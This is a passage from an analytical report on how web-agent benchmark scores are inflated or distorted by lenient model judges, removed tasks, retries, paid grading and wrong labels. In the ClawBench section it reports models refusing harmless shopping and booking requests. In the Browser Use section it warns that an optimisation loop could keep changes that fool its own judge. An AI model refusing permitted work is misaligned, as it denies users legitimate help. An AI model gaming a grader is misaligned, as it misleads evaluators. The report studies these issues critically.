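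The fixed rules had a higher precision, 83.8 percent, but recognized only 55.9 percent of the successes. In one WebArena task, the agent has to name the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. If it answers in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park, the rule rejects the answer because it accepts only the park's name by itself. A rule can also contain a wrong reference answer. The table shows the success rates on the WebArena tasks in the collection.

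| Model behind the agent | People | GPT-4o as judge | Fixed rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1% | 64.1% | 30.8% |
| GPT-4o | 42.3% | 50.0% | 25.6% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3% | 52.6% | 29.5% |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4% | 27.6% | 18.4% |

The judge overstated every agent's score and the rules understated it, but the size of these errors varied widely between agents. Human graders scored GPT-4o nine points above Qwen2.5-VL, whereas both automatic methods scored Qwen2.5-VL higher.

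Lenient grading affects comparisons between benchmarks. Operator scored 87 percent on WebVoyager, where GPT-4o graded its attempts, and 58.1 percent on WebArena, which normally uses fixed rules. Some of the 29-point gap may come from GPT-4o grading more leniently than fixed rules would.

### Newer judges

Judges improved a good deal in 2026. Dong and colleagues built NavEval, a judge that receives the agent's actions, the last screenshot, and the requests the browser sends to the website. These requests contain the exact search terms and filters, which are often hard to read from a screenshot. The table compares how well NavEval and the older judges agree with people on Online-Mind2Web and on the new tasks in *WebRetriever*.

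| Judge | Model | Online-Mind2Web | WebRetriever |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | GPT-4o | 73.9% | 65.2% |
| WebVoyager's judge | o4-mini | 78.7% | 70.8% |
| WebVoyager's judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 77.1% |
| WebJudge | GPT-4o | 83.6% | 71.2% |
| WebJudge | o4-mini | 85.7% | 75.1% |
| WebJudge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | not reported | 81.0% |
| NavEval | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 97.0% (three agents) | 91.2% |

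A better model helps every method. Agents completed only about 20 to 30 percent of the *WebRetriever* tasks, depending on whether they had a manual for the website. A judge that rejected every attempt would have matched people's verdicts 70 to 80 percent of the time, about as often as most of the older judges did. NavEval is clearly better, though still slightly lenient. Without the manuals, it put the agents' average success rate at 23.6 percent, compared with 21.1 percent when people judged the attempts.

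Rosset and colleagues built a grader called the Universal Verifier. It writes a list of criteria for the task before it sees the attempt, picks the most relevant screenshots for each criterion, and checks the agent's final answer against those screenshots. They report that it passes only 1 to 8 percent of failed attempts and agrees with people as often as people agree with each other. Some of the improvement over older judges may come from the model, since the verifier runs on GPT-5.2 and the judges they compared it with normally run on GPT-4o and o4-mini. They also refined the design over 32 experiments by checking it against human labels, so it may do worse on other kinds of attempts.

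Some disagreement will remain however good the judges get, because people differ on what counts as success. Rosset and colleagues assume that a user would forgive an agent for rounding $5.95 to $6, but not for adding a warranty nobody asked for. WebJudge's rule about filters is much stricter. An agent could get different scores under these two standards even if neither judge misread a screenshot.

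Other tests from 2026 produced mixed results. *WebForge* (Yuan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding from another benchmark, BrowserArena, that GPT-4o's judgments matched people's on only 68 percent of attempts. WebForge's own benchmark mostly avoids this problem. Some of its simulated websites compute a code from the agent's actions, and the judge only has to compare this code with the correct one. In *SCALECUA* (2026), which covers work in desktop and scientific software, programs used as judges agreed with experts on 82.5 percent of 160 attempts.

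Two of the autumn's tests suggest that newer judges are more likely to be too strict than too lenient. For *CUA-Universe* (2026), three people regraded attempts at tasks in 16 applications. Of 480 attempts the model judge had accepted, 475 were full successes, 5 were partial successes and none was a failure. Of 480 it had rejected, 25 were full successes. *Back to Basics* (2026) compares a model judge with coded checks on web tasks. The two agreed on 90.5 to 95.9 percent of attempts, depending on the agent. A person then reviewed a sample of the attempts that only one of them had passed, and usually agreed with the pass. The person sided with the judge on 34 of the 36 attempts that only the judge had passed, and with the coded checks on 19 of the 24 that only the checks had passed.

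Even a very good judge can miss most of the failures of an agent that scores close to 100 percent. The browser-control harness with Claude Fable 5 scored 99.2 percent on 615 tasks, so its judge, GPT-5.5, rejected only five attempts. If GPT-5.5 agreed with people 97 percent of the time on these attempts, it made about 18 errors. At most five could be false fails, so at least 13 were false passes. The agent would then have failed 13 to 23 tasks instead of five, and its true success rate would be between 96 and 98 percent.

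## How much did removed tasks and changed conditions raise the scores?

Developers who test an agent on WebVoyager decide which of the 643 tasks to run, how to word them, and what to do when a website blocks the agent. They have made these decisions so differently that their scores would be hard to compare even with perfect grading. *Emergence WebVoyager* reviews the tasks and compares the procedures of 11 earlier tests. It describes 11 shortcomings, five in the tasks and six in how developers ran, graded and reported the tests.

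### Dates, verbs and missing websites

More than 75 tasks contain fixed dates that have since passed. One is to find a hotel in Bali from 1 to 4 January 2024. Nobody can search for a room on a past night, so developers have to choose new dates, and there is no standard method. Agent-E's developers added eight months, Zunic moved each year forward by one, and many others don't say how they chose. The choice can change how hard a task is, because on some sites the agent has to click through a calendar month by month. The auditors replaced the fixed dates with placeholders, which a script fills in on the day of the test with dates a set number of days ahead, such as 20 for the hotel in Bali.

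Another task is to "book" a highly rated hotel near the Louvre for the weekend of 3 to 5 March 2024. Taken literally, this requires a reservation and probably a payment, but the auditors think tasks like this are often meant only as requests to find a hotel. An agent that stops at the hotel's page could therefore pass with one grader and fail with another. Aime's developers recorded a success on their version of the task, although their agent presumably didn't pay for a room. The dates also don't match a weekend. They run from a Sunday to a Tuesday in 2024, and Aime's developers changed only the year, to 2026, when they run from a Tuesday to a Thursday.

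Many instructions also don't say which website to use. An agent asked to find a vegetarian lasagna recipe with zucchini and at least four stars starts on Allrecipes, but it can go to another site or a search engine if it gets stuck. The auditors added the website to each instruction and fail an agent that completes the task anywhere else. They argue that companies often limit agents to approved sites. That is reasonable to test, but it makes the benchmark stricter than many home users would be.

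Some tasks depend on the time of day. One is to find locksmiths in Texas City that are open now but not open 24 hours, which may be impossible at three in the morning, so the auditors changed "now" to 10 a.m. Other tasks don't define success clearly. If the task is to search for the latest preprints about quantum computing, some graders will accept a page of search results, and others will expect the answer to name a paper.

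### Location, blocking and retries

The same task can be harder in one country than in another. ESPN's homepage shows or hides sports such as ice hockey depending on the visitor's location, and sites in the European Union may open with a cookie banner that the agent has to dismiss. Agent-E's developers ran their tests from India. The auditors could not establish a location for eight of the eleven tests they compared.

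CAPTCHAs cause larger differences. He and colleagues tried to avoid sites that use them, but Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary now show them to some suspected bots. Browser Use completed 91 percent of the Cambridge Dictionary tasks in December 2024, while TinyFish's agent completed 67 percent in May 2026. Looking up a word hasn't become harder, so most of this difference probably comes from the agents' access to the site. *Back to Basics* tested two versions of an agent on the same tasks, and 93 percent of the 86 attempts ended with the agent reporting a bot check.

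Agent-E's developers counted a blocked attempt as a failure, but most developers don't report how they counted blocked attempts. The choice can greatly change a strong agent's score. In *#1 on WebVoyager*, Le reports that TinyFish's agent completed 91.1 percent of 641 tasks. TinyFish commissioned the test from an outside lab, and GPT-4o graded the results. Le attributes three quarters of the agent's 57 or so failures to blocks, CAPTCHAs and timeouts. Excluding those roughly 43 tasks would raise the score to almost 98 percent.

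Some developers work around the blocks. *Surfer 2* (2025) describes using rotating proxies, which send the agent's requests through changing network addresses, and moving all the tasks that depend on Google to Bing. Its 97.1 percent score is therefore partly based on tasks run on Bing instead of Google.

Retries can also raise a score. Suppose an agent completes 90 percent of tasks when its browser works, but the connection drops in one attempt out of ten. It scores 81 percent without retries and almost 90 percent if the developer restarts each broken attempt up to five times. Microsoft's team used this rule for *Fara-7B* and never retried an attempt that finished with a wrong answer. The auditors' similar rules allow a retry after a CAPTCHA or an outage, but not after the agent makes a mistake or its own software crashes. A person may step in only to solve a CAPTCHA on a website that the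 task requires.

### Who removed what

Some tasks on live websites become impossible. Aime's developers removed a task about the Market Data section of BBC News, which disappeared in a redesign, and one about a chatbot on Hugging Face that its owner had deleted. A third task required an access key that the agent didn't have.

Other removals were matters of judgment. The auditors think many of the 55 tasks that Browser Use's developers removed as impossible were only difficult. Zunic's examples of impossible tasks include one about chocolate chip cookie recipes. Skyvern, a company that sells browser automation, kept a task of this kind but made it easier by changing "five-star rated" to "at least a 4.5-star rating". The original wording can require going through several pages of results. Skyvern also removed a task about when the Apple Vision Pro headset would be released, because the headset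 was already on sale. Aime's developers kept the same task five months later and recorded a success.

The table shows what several developers changed. In the last column, every removed task counts as a failure.

| Web agent | Tasks removed | Other known changes | Reported score | Score with removed tasks as failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser Use, December 2024 | 55 | Years changed | 89.1% | 81.2% |
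| Project Mariner, December 2024 | Number not stated | None stated | 83.5% | Unknown |
| Operator, January 2025 | 35 | None stated | 87% | 82.3% |
| Skyvern 2.0, January 2025 | 8 | Dates changed, some tasks made easier | 85.85% | 84.8% |
| Convergence, January 2025 | 3 | None stated | 82% | 81.6% |
| Aime Browser-Use, June 2025 | 16 | Dates changed | 92.3% | 90.0% |
| Surfer 2, October 2025 | 53 | Google tasks moved to Bing | 97.1% | 89.1% |
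| TinyFish, May 2026 | 2 | 101 tasks with outdated answers updated | 91.1% | 90.8% |
| browser-control with Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | 28 | None stated | 99.2% | 94.9% |

The audit lists the number of tasks removed for Operator as unknown, but OpenAI had published it in January 2025, with a warning that scores based on different sets of removed tasks may not be comparable. For Browser Use, removing 55 tasks from 643 leaves 588, but Zunic reports a score on 586.

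Browser Use's agent completed 89.1 percent of 586 tasks, or about 522. The full list has 643 tasks, so if the grading was right, the agent would have scored at least 81.2 percent on it. The fair score is higher because some of the 57 removed tasks really were impossible, and an agent shouldn't lose points for failing those. If all 57 were impossible, the fair score is 89.1 percent. If about half were possible and the agent would have failed every one of them, the fair score is 85 percent.

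Removing tasks therefore added at most about eight points to the scores of the agents in the table, and less than three for several of them. This is enough to change a ranking. Of the four scores from December 2024 and January 2025 that we can recalculate, Browser Use's is the highest as reported and the lowest when removed tasks count as failures. But the recalculated scores are all between 81 and 85 percent, each with a margin of error of about three points, so they are too close to rank the agents reliably. Removal also cannot explain the best results of 2026, since the browser-control harness with Claude Fable 5 scores almost 95 percent even when removed tasks count as failures.

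The last column doesn't correct for edits, so a success on a task the developer made easier still counts in full. Steel.dev's notes list 47 edited prompts for the browser-control run with Claude Opus 4.8, and a reader would have to compare each one with the original to know whether the edits helped the agent.

Later tests did not consistently remove more tasks, as they should have if tasks simply broke as the websites aged. Skyvern removed far fewer tasks than Browser Use's developers had a month earlier. In October 2025, the month of Surfer 2's report, Google removed 84, including one to check the price of a purple iPhone 14 Plus, according to its *computer use eval additional info* (2025). Seven months later, TinyFish removed only two tasks but updated the answers to 101. Most of the variation must come from how much effort developers put into repairing tasks before giving up on them.

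### One agent, two task lists

*Back to Basics* measured the effect of removing tasks more directly. It tested one web agent, built on the small open model Qwen3.5-4B, on all 643 tasks, with GPT-4o judging the attempts. The agent scored 60.3 percent on the full list. Excluding 107 tasks from the calculation raised its score to 69.2 percent on the remaining 536.

They removed the 107 tasks in three steps:

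- 48 tasks that the *Fara-7B* team had treated as impossible
- all 43 Cambridge Dictionary tasks, because of the bot checks
- 16 tasks that they had run with outdated wording from 2023 and 2024

They removed tasks because of the website or the task's wording, never because of whether the agent had completed them. They identified the blocked site, Cambridge Dictionary, partly from this agent's own attempts. But no other site stopped more than 2.4 percent of the attempts, so the choice was hardly arbitrary.

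The judge passed 17 of the 107 removed tasks, or 16 percent. Some of those tasks may have been possible after all, and some of the passes may have been false. The increase in the score follows from a short formula:

increase = share of tasks removed × (success rate on the kept tasks − success rate on the removed tasks)

The increase here is 0.166 × (69.2 − 15.9), or 8.9 points. The same researchers also removed 20 of the 300 Online-Mind2Web tasks because websites had blocked the agent. That score rose only from 25.7 to 26.1 percent, because they removed fewer tasks and the agent also failed most of the tasks they kept.

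The formula implies that removing impossible tasks raises a strong agent's score more than a weak one's. An agent that completed 95 percent of the kept WebVoyager tasks and 16 percent of the removed ones would gain 13 points. A stronger agent would probably complete more of the removed tasks that were possible, which would reduce the gain.

The lower score isn't necessarily more accurate. If the 48 tasks were impossible, a perfect agent could score no more than 92.5 percent on the full list, and the missing points would not reflect its ability. The blocked dictionary is harder to classify. A user on the same network would have got no definition from the agent, so 60.3 percent is closer to what that user would have experienced, while 69.2 percent better measures how well the agent operates a website it can access.

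Even the list of 48 removed tasks is doubtful. WebVoyager has 595 tasks without them, but the browser-control harness with Claude Fable 5 passed 610 in June 2026. Unless the judge counted failed attempts as passes, at least 15 of the 48 were possible in some form, perhaps after editing.

### The re-test of Operator

The auditors built a revised benchmark, also called Emergence WebVoyager, with 45 tasks for search engines and 35 for each of the other 14 websites, or 535 in total. For each task, they wrote guidelines that define success and list acceptable answers. They then ran OpenAI's Operator on the tasks, and people graded the recordings. The dates in one of their examples suggest they were preparing tasks around the end of April 2025, a few months after OpenAI published its score of 87 percent.

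Operator completed 68.6 percent of the revised tasks, including 100 percent of those on Apple's website and 35 percent of those on Booking. With only 35 tasks per site, the Booking result has a margin of error of about 16 points, but the difference between the two sites is too large for chance to explain. If the revised Booking tasks mostly repeat one workflow, as the original ones do, a single weakness, such as trouble with the calendar, could have caused most of Operator's failures there. Attempts took from 29 seconds to almost 23 minutes.

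The gap between 87 and 68.6 percent is about 18 points, with a margin of error of about five, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Unclear grading is also an unlikely cause, because the auditors report that their annotators agreed on 95.9 percent of verdicts. Even if every disagreement had been decided against Operator, its score would be only about four points too low.

The two scores come from different tests, but the harder tasks in the revised version can explain only part of the gap. About 10 percent of its tasks require deeper reasoning, longer navigation or content that changes quickly. Even if Operator failed all of these, it completed about 76 percent of the others, which is still 11 points below OpenAI's figure of 87 percent. The requirement to use a particular website must have lowered its score further, though the published results don't show by how much. GPT-4o's lenient grading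 may account for much of the rest. If GPT-4o passed 30 percent of Operator's failures and rejected none of its successes, Operator's true success rate on OpenAI's test was about 81 percent.

The tasks that OpenAI removed probably matter less, since they can account for at most about five points.

The auditors also had a commercial interest in the result. Emergence AI makes a competing web agent, Agent-E, and advertised its performance in *Our Agent-E SOTA Results on the WebVoyager Benchmark*. It also offers Emergence Web Agent, a tool for automating work on websites, according to its *Integration Examples* page. Two of the auditors, Akkil and Abuelsaad, had co-written the *Agent-E* paper. The auditors tested only Operator on the revised benchmark, so we can't tell how far Agent-E's score of 73.2 percent would have fallen. However, they published the tasks and the annotation tool, so readers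 can repeat the test.

In late 2025, *Fara-7B* reported that computer-use-preview, a related OpenAI model that developers could use in their own software, scored 70.9 percent on WebVoyager in Microsoft's tests. GPT-4o graded the attempts, as it had for OpenAI, and Microsoft's team had removed about 48 impossible tasks. Neither strict human graders nor harder tasks can therefore explain why this score is 16 points below OpenAI's. The gap could come from other differences, since the model was not identical to the original Operator, ran in a different harness, and had at most 100 steps instead of 200.

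The 68.6 percent comes from a harder test with stricter rules, so it isn't a corrected version of the 87 percent. The re-test still makes it likely that OpenAI's figure was too high, and the related model's lower score also supports this. A true rate of around 80 percent on the original tasks would fit most of the evidence.

### Keeping the tasks current

WebVoyager's creators, He and colleagues, have not actively maintained it, according to the auditors, so each developer has had to repair it alone. The auditors propose that when a task becomes impossible, the benchmark's maintainers should remove it for everyone and recalculate all earlier scores. This would work only if developers published a verdict for every task, as Skyvern and Aime's developers did.

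Newer live benchmarks have the same problem. *WebFovea* (2026) reports an October 2026 test on 100 public tasks from WebRetriever, which Dong and colleagues released the same year. In 13 tasks, the reference answer no longer matched the website or used a different definition, such as a gas's warming effect over 100 years when the site gives it over 20. The researchers could not reach 16 websites from their network. They suggest storing each reference answer with a dated screenshot of the evidence, so that later users can tell whether the agent is wrong or the page has changed.

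For KNOWS, another live benchmark, *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) lists 23 web addresses and 20 tasks with answers taken from websites. The KNOWS team has committed to checking these by hand at regular intervals because it doesn't yet trust automatic checks. It will publish any change as a new version and archive the old one, so that each score belongs to a known set of tasks.

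## Did the harder web benchmark hold up?

Online-Mind2Web stayed difficult for about a year. When Xue and colleagues published it in April 2025, human graders gave the best web agent, OpenAI's Operator, a success rate of 61.3 percent on the 300 tasks. Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use reached 69.0 percent that October. On 19 November, the start-up Yutori announced in *Introducing Navigator* (2025) that Navigator, an agent built on its own model, n1, had reached 78.7 percent.

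Yutori released the next version, Navigator n1.5, on 6 May 2026 with a score of 94.5 percent from its own evaluation. Outside graders then raised the score to 97.3 percent, and on 2 July Yutori added a note to *Introducing Navigator n1.5* (2026) saying that the agent was essentially "solving" the benchmark. On 5 August another start-up, Hark, announced its agent Handoff with a score of 97.7 percent, as Enterprise DNA (2026) reported. The leaderboard in Careerflow's *Assessing the Real State of Web Agents* lists Handoff at 97.67 percent, or 293 of 300 tasks. Navigator n1.5 completed 292, and a difference of one task is too small to show which agent is better.

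Other developers reported scores above 90 percent without outside human graders.

| Reported | Web agent | Success rate | Who or what graded it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Operator | 61.3% | People, for Xue and colleagues |
| October 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | People |
| November 2025 | Navigator n1 | 78.7% | People at Halluminate, a partner of Yutori |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 | 92.8% | OpenAI, by an undisclosed method |
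| March or April 2026 | Browser Use Cloud | 97% | Browser Use's own model judge |
| July 2026 | Navigator n1.5 | 97.3% | People at Careerflow, with the benchmark's creators |
| July 2026 | Muse Spark 1.1 | 90.2% | Yutori, a competitor, following the official guidelines |
| By July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.1% | Browserbase's automatic evaluation |
| August 2026 | Hark Handoff | 97.67% | People |

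Enterprise DNA compares Handoff's score with those of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. Each score comes from a different kind of grading, so some of Handoff's 5- and 14-point leads may be due to the grading rather than the agents.

### Human grading for a fee

The OSU NLP Group, the Ohio State University team behind the benchmark, keeps separate leaderboards for automatic and human grading, and has outsourced the human grading to the company Careerflow. A developer first runs WebJudge, the benchmark's model judge, then pays Careerflow $3,500 to grade all 300 trajectories, or about $12 each. Several reviewers judge each trajectory, and a further check settles any disagreements. Careerflow gives the developer a verdict and the evidence for every task, and sends the result to the leaderboard.

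This is a clear improvement on WebVoyager, where most developers ran the judge themselves, but the graders still depend on fees from the companies they grade. The fee is the same whatever the score, but a grader known for harsh verdicts could lose customers. Careerflow also donates part of the fee to the OSU NLP Group, so the benchmark's creators benefit from further submissions. Later submissions cost $10 per trajectory. If a developer could resubmit only the tasks its agent had failed, its score could only rise, as in Browser Use's one-sided review of its WebVoyager attempts.

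One of Careerflow's customers, an agent called Blink, reports a perfect score. Jain (2026), in *Online Mind2Web*, presented the result in February 2026 under a title that calls it the benchmark "no one else can beat". A perfect score on live websites requires all 300 tasks to be possible on the day of the test, which is unlikely, and Blink is not among the five agents on the leaderboard that Careerflow displays. Handoff's 97.67 percent is therefore a safer figure to treat as the highest score.

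The gap between human graders' scores and WebJudge's has also widened. In early 2025, WebJudge's score for Operator was only three points below the human one. Gemini 2.5 Computer Use scored 69.0 percent with human graders and 57.3 percent with WebJudge, and Navigator n1 scored 78.7 and 64.7. WebJudge's verdicts on Navigator must therefore have differed from the human graders' on at least 14 of every 100 attempts.

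Either WebJudge rejects more good attempts by newer agents, or the newer graders are more lenient than the people who graded Operator. Halluminate, which graded Navigator n1, had built another benchmark with Yutori, so it was not a fully independent choice. Careerflow's graders also scored Navigator n1.5 almost three points higher than Yutori itself had. None of this proves that the human grading is too lenient. The new graders could test this by assessing some of the 2025 trajectories, for which the OSU NLP Group has published its original human verdicts.

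### How Browser Use reached 97 percent

Browser Use completed 30.0 percent of the tasks in Xue and colleagues' test, and the company reported 97 percent about a year later. Müller, its chief executive, explains in *How we built the best browser agent with Auto-Research* that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, did much of the work. The company gave Claude Code a command-line tool for running evaluations and reading the results. In each session, Claude Code worked unsupervised through 20 cycles of trying to improve the harness. Many sessions ran in parallel, and the company pursued only the most promising versions. It told Claude Code to make large changes because random variation between runs hides the effect of small ones.

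The most useful change was to let the web agent write Python code to read a page's HTML and extract data. Before, it could only use tools such as clicking and typing, which it also kept. Müller thinks writing code is closer to what language models learn in training. Claude Code also fixed hundreds of unusual cases, and the company made its browsers harder for websites to identify as bots.

The benchmark's original judge relied on screenshots, so it could not grade such an agent correctly. A program can collect thousands of items that never appear in a screenshot, and the judge would treat them as invented. Browser Use therefore built a new judge, itself an agent, and adjusted it until its verdicts matched those of people. Müller calls this step key to making the loop work but gives no agreement rate.

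Using the same judge to improve the agent and to grade it is risky. A loop that keeps whatever raises the score will keep changes that help the agent complete tasks, but also changes that lead the judge to mark failures as successes. Outsiders can at least check the results, because the company published its prompts, results and verdicts. OpenAI published nothing comparable for GPT-5.4. Rival agents' scores also vary by source. Müller puts TinyFish's agent at 81 percent, whereas Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web* leaderboard puts it at 90.

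Another danger is overfitting, which means improving an agent on particular test tasks in ways that don't help with others. Müller acknowledges that the loop tends to overfit, and says that when merging its changes, he spent most of his time rejecting those that fitted only one task. The company also kept some of its tasks out of the loop's training set and used them for validation. The improved agent then scored higher on older datasets that the loop had never been given.

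He doesn't say how many of Online-Mind2Web's 300 tasks were in the training set, but we can calculate how much they could have raised the score. The agent failed about nine tasks. If half of the 300 were training tasks and all nine failures were among the other 150, it completed 141 of those, or 94 percent. If only 60 tasks were unseen, the figure could be as low as 85 percent, but even that is much better than 30 percent.

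Choosing the best of many versions can also inflate a score. Suppose 20 versions of an agent all have a true success rate of 95 percent. With 300 tasks, their scores vary by chance with a standard deviation of up to 1.3 points, so the best of the 20 could easily score 97 percent. If Browser Use published its best result from many runs, a point or two of that score may be luck.

### Better agents or a familiar test?

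Scores above 90 percent on Online-Mind2Web raise the same questions that WebVoyager's did, but some of the answers are different. People graded the two best scores on the leaderboard, so a lenient model judge can't explain them. Developers also kept the full task list, which they had shortened for WebVoyager. Müller says Browser Use kept all 300 tasks, and the results for Navigator n1.5 and Handoff correspond to whole numbers of tasks out of 300. The tasks weren't mostly simple lookups either. The agent that only searches Google completed 22 percent of them, so Handoff must have completed at least 97 percent of the rest.

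Scores rose most on the longer tasks. The table shows human-graded results by difficulty. The Claude 3.7 results come from Steel.dev, and the rest come from Careerflow.

| Web agent | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 90.4% | 49.0% | 32.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 77.1% | 71.3% | 55.4% |
| Navigator n1 | 90.1% | 76.2% | 71.1% |
| Navigator n1.5 | 100% | 96.5% | 96.1% |
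| Hark Handoff | 100% | 95.04% | 100% |

In early 2025, long tasks were the agents' main weakness. By August 2026, the best agent completed all of them, and its seven failures were all on medium tasks. A gain in ability could explain this change, but so could tuning on the test. A team that studies its agent's failures will spend most of its time on hard tasks because most of the failures are there.

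Developers have had ample opportunity to tune their agents to the benchmark. The tasks have been public since April 2025 and have always used the same 136 websites. The OSU NLP Group asks developers not to use the tasks as training data, but it can't enforce this. Even without training a model on the tasks, a company can run them repeatedly and fix whatever breaks, as Browser Use's loop did on its training set, and the request doesn't clearly rule this out.

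Changes to the websites should have lowered the scores. Online-Mind2Web would have lost about a third of its tasks by July 2026 if they had gone out of date as fast as Mind2Web's. The true loss must be smaller, since the Mind2Web figure includes tasks that were still possible but had an outdated reference trajectory. But a score of 97 percent leaves room for almost no broken tasks, so someone must have repaired them or the graders must have accepted reasonable substitutes.

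There is some evidence that the maintainers have repaired the benchmark. The original list had 74 hard tasks, but Navigator's scores of 71.1 and 96.1 percent don't correspond to any whole number of tasks out of 74. They do correspond to 54 and 73 out of 76. The maintainers have apparently replaced or reclassified at least a few tasks, so the scores from 2025 and 2026 come from slightly different tests.

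A better way to detect tuning is to check whether an agent also improved on other tests. Between n1 and n1.5, Navigator gained almost 19 points on Online-Mind2Web. According to Yutori, it also gained 16 on Navi-Bench v2, which covers everyday consumer tasks such as checking a restaurant's availability or finding tickets on Google Flights. On Westworld, a set of simulated shops and travel sites, it gained only one point, but it had started at 92 percent.

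The Navi-Bench result is encouraging because code, not a lenient grader, checks the state of the page. The benchmark also fills in current dates at the start of each run, as the auditors' revised version of WebVoyager does. However, Yutori helped build Navi-Bench and trained n1 on a larger collection of tasks with the same kind of automatic check, so some of the 16 points may reflect practice on similar tasks.

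The results for GPT-5.4 are a more independent check. OpenAI reported 92.8 percent, while Microsoft's researchers, using their own harness and WebJudge, measured 83.4 percent for an agent built on the same model. The Microsoft result is still 22 points above Operator's human-graded score, and the researchers had little reason to tune a competitor's model. So most of the rise since 2025 is probably real. Tuning, lucky runs and generous grading could well account for several points at the top, where differences of that size determine the order of the leading agents.

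### Weaker agents are still far apart

The benchmark remains useful for smaller and older systems. The *Online Mind2Web* page of Princeton University's HAL leaderboard lists 22 runs of models from 2025 in two open-source harnesses, SeeAct and Browser Use, with scores from 18 to 42 percent. GPT-5 scored 42.3 percent in SeeAct and 32.0 percent in Browser Use, while Microsoft's team got 57.7 percent from the same model with its own software. A harness can matter as much as several months of progress in models. Princeton has stopped adding new models to the leaderboard to focus on measuring agents' reliability.

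In *BrowserForge*, Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark to test a training method. They had agents invent and carry out tasks on about 203,000 websites, then trained a small open model on a filtered part of the resulting trajectories. They also removed web addresses that overlapped with test benchmarks. The model's success rate rose from 25.7 to 33.3 percent, as graded by WebJudge-7B, a small version of the benchmark's judge. The gain of 23 tasks is enough to suggest that the training helped. At the top of the leaderboard, an agent much better than Handoff could complete at most seven more tasks.

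In August 2026, Yutori's *Navigator n2* (2026) reported the company's next model on a different test, OSWorld 2.0, where it earned 65.2 percent in partial credit. The change of test also reflects the model's wider purpose, since n2 operates whole desktops and its predecessors were limited to browsers.

### ClawBench

Online-Mind2Web mostly tests finding things. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can also order, book, apply and post. The benchmark, published in April 2026, has 153 tasks on 144 live websites. People proposed tasks for websites they regularly use, and annotators wrote precise instructions and completed each task themselves.

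One task is to order a single Pad Thai on Uber Eats, delivered to the user's home, with the note "no peanuts". The agent receives a file with a fictional user's name, address and phone number, and an email account for signing in. It has 30 minutes to find a restaurant, fill the cart and place the order. An attempt passes only if it reaches the end of checkout with one Pad Thai, the right address and the note.

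To keep agents from placing thousands of real orders, the annotators identified the request that a browser sends to the website at the final step. The software records that request and blocks it before it arrives, while the rest of the live site works normally. A judge running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares the recording of the agent's attempt with the human recording.

Zhang and colleagues ran eight models in the same harness, OpenClaw. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed the most tasks, at 33.3 percent, followed by Qwen 3.5 at 26.1 percent and GLM-5 at 24.2 percent. GPT-5.4, which scored 92.8 percent on Online-Mind2Web, completed 6.5 percent. Of the 153 tasks, 68 were not completed by any model, and none were completed by all eight.

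Many of these failures had little to do with navigating websites. Bot checks blocked some attempts, and models refused some harmless requests because of their safety rules. Agents often reached the final confirmation but didn't press the button. GPT-5.4 used only 13 tool calls per task on average and ended 85 attempts early. Claude Sonnet 4.6, by contrast, used a median of 120 calls on failed attempts and 64 on successful ones, often because it kept retrying.

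The judge is also less reliable than its agreement rates suggest. It agreed with people on 93.5 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's attempts and 85.0 percent of GPT-5.4's. The judge passed 10 of GPT-5.4's attempts and people passed 13, but they disagreed on 23, so they never passed the same attempt. Two graders who picked 10 and 13 attempts at random would agree about 86 percent of the time, so the judge did no better than chance at identifying this model's successes. GPT-5.4's success rate was very low either way, at 6.5 percent according to the judge and 8.5 percent according to people.

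The scores depended heavily on the harness, the software around the model. Ecosyste.ms' *ClawBench* page, a copy of the project's own documentation from about the end of May 2026, lists newer results for the same 153 tasks with a different harness, Hermes. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rose from 33.3 to 56.9 percent and GPT-5.4 from 6.5 to 25.5 percent. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 61.4 percent, or 94 tasks, which is nine more than all eight models together had completed in the first test. The low scores in that test were therefore partly due to the harness, and a developer who tuned one for ClawBench might raise them much further.

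The project has also released a second set of 130 tasks, on which Claude Opus 4.7 leads with 44.6 percent, followed by GPT-5.5 with 35.4 percent. The judge passes an attempt if nothing in the final request contradicts the instruction, a lenient rule much like the one WebVoyager's judge uses. If unclear cases count as failures, Claude Opus 4.7 falls to 24.6 percent and GPT-5.5 to 18.5 percent. The 20-point drop in the leading score is about twice the gap between the two models under the lenient rule. The judge, DeepSeek V4 Pro, is also one of the ranked models.

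Like ClawBench, Odysseys is a recent live-web test with much lower scores. It comes from Carnegie Mellon University and has 200 long tasks based on people's real browsing sessions. The best model fully completed 44.5 percent of them, according to NameOcean's *Web Agents Just Met Their Match*. The ClawBench results predate Claude Fable 5 and later models, so the best agents of late 2026 would probably do better.

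Researchers are already adapting agents to ClawBench too. *Scalable Behaviour Cloning on Browser Using via Skill Distillation* (June 2026) describes a system that attempts the tasks, then turns successful demonstrations into written instructions called skills. It can also use the benchmark's grading criteria and human recordings to write them. On later runs, the agent receives the skill that matches the task. Its ClawBench score on those runs therefore measures how well it completes a task after receiving advice based partly on a correct solution, though the design could be sensible for a product whose users repeat the same errands.

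## How do wrong labels distort scores near the top?

Even a judge that never misreads an attempt will give a wrong verdict if the task's label (its reference answer, test or success condition) is wrong. If the reference answer gives a museum's old closing time, an agent that reports the new one is marked wrong. A few errors like this make up a small share of the failures of an agent that scores 40 percent, but they can account for half the failures of one that scores 90 percent.

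### The ceiling of a 300-task benchmark

Suppose 15 of a benchmark's 300 tasks, or 5 percent, have labels that reject every correct attempt. A faultless agent would pass the other 285 and score 95 percent. This is the benchmark's ceiling, the highest score a faultless agent could get given the wrong labels and impossible tasks. The table shows what various scores would mean for an agent that always fails the 15 faulty tasks.

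| Score | Failures | Faulty tasks as a share of failures | Success rate on the 285 sound tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 180 | 8% | 42.1% |
| 70% | 90 | 17% | 73.7% |
| 90% | 30 | 50% | 94.7% |
| 94% | 18 | 83% | 98.9% |
| 95% | 15 | 100% | 100% |

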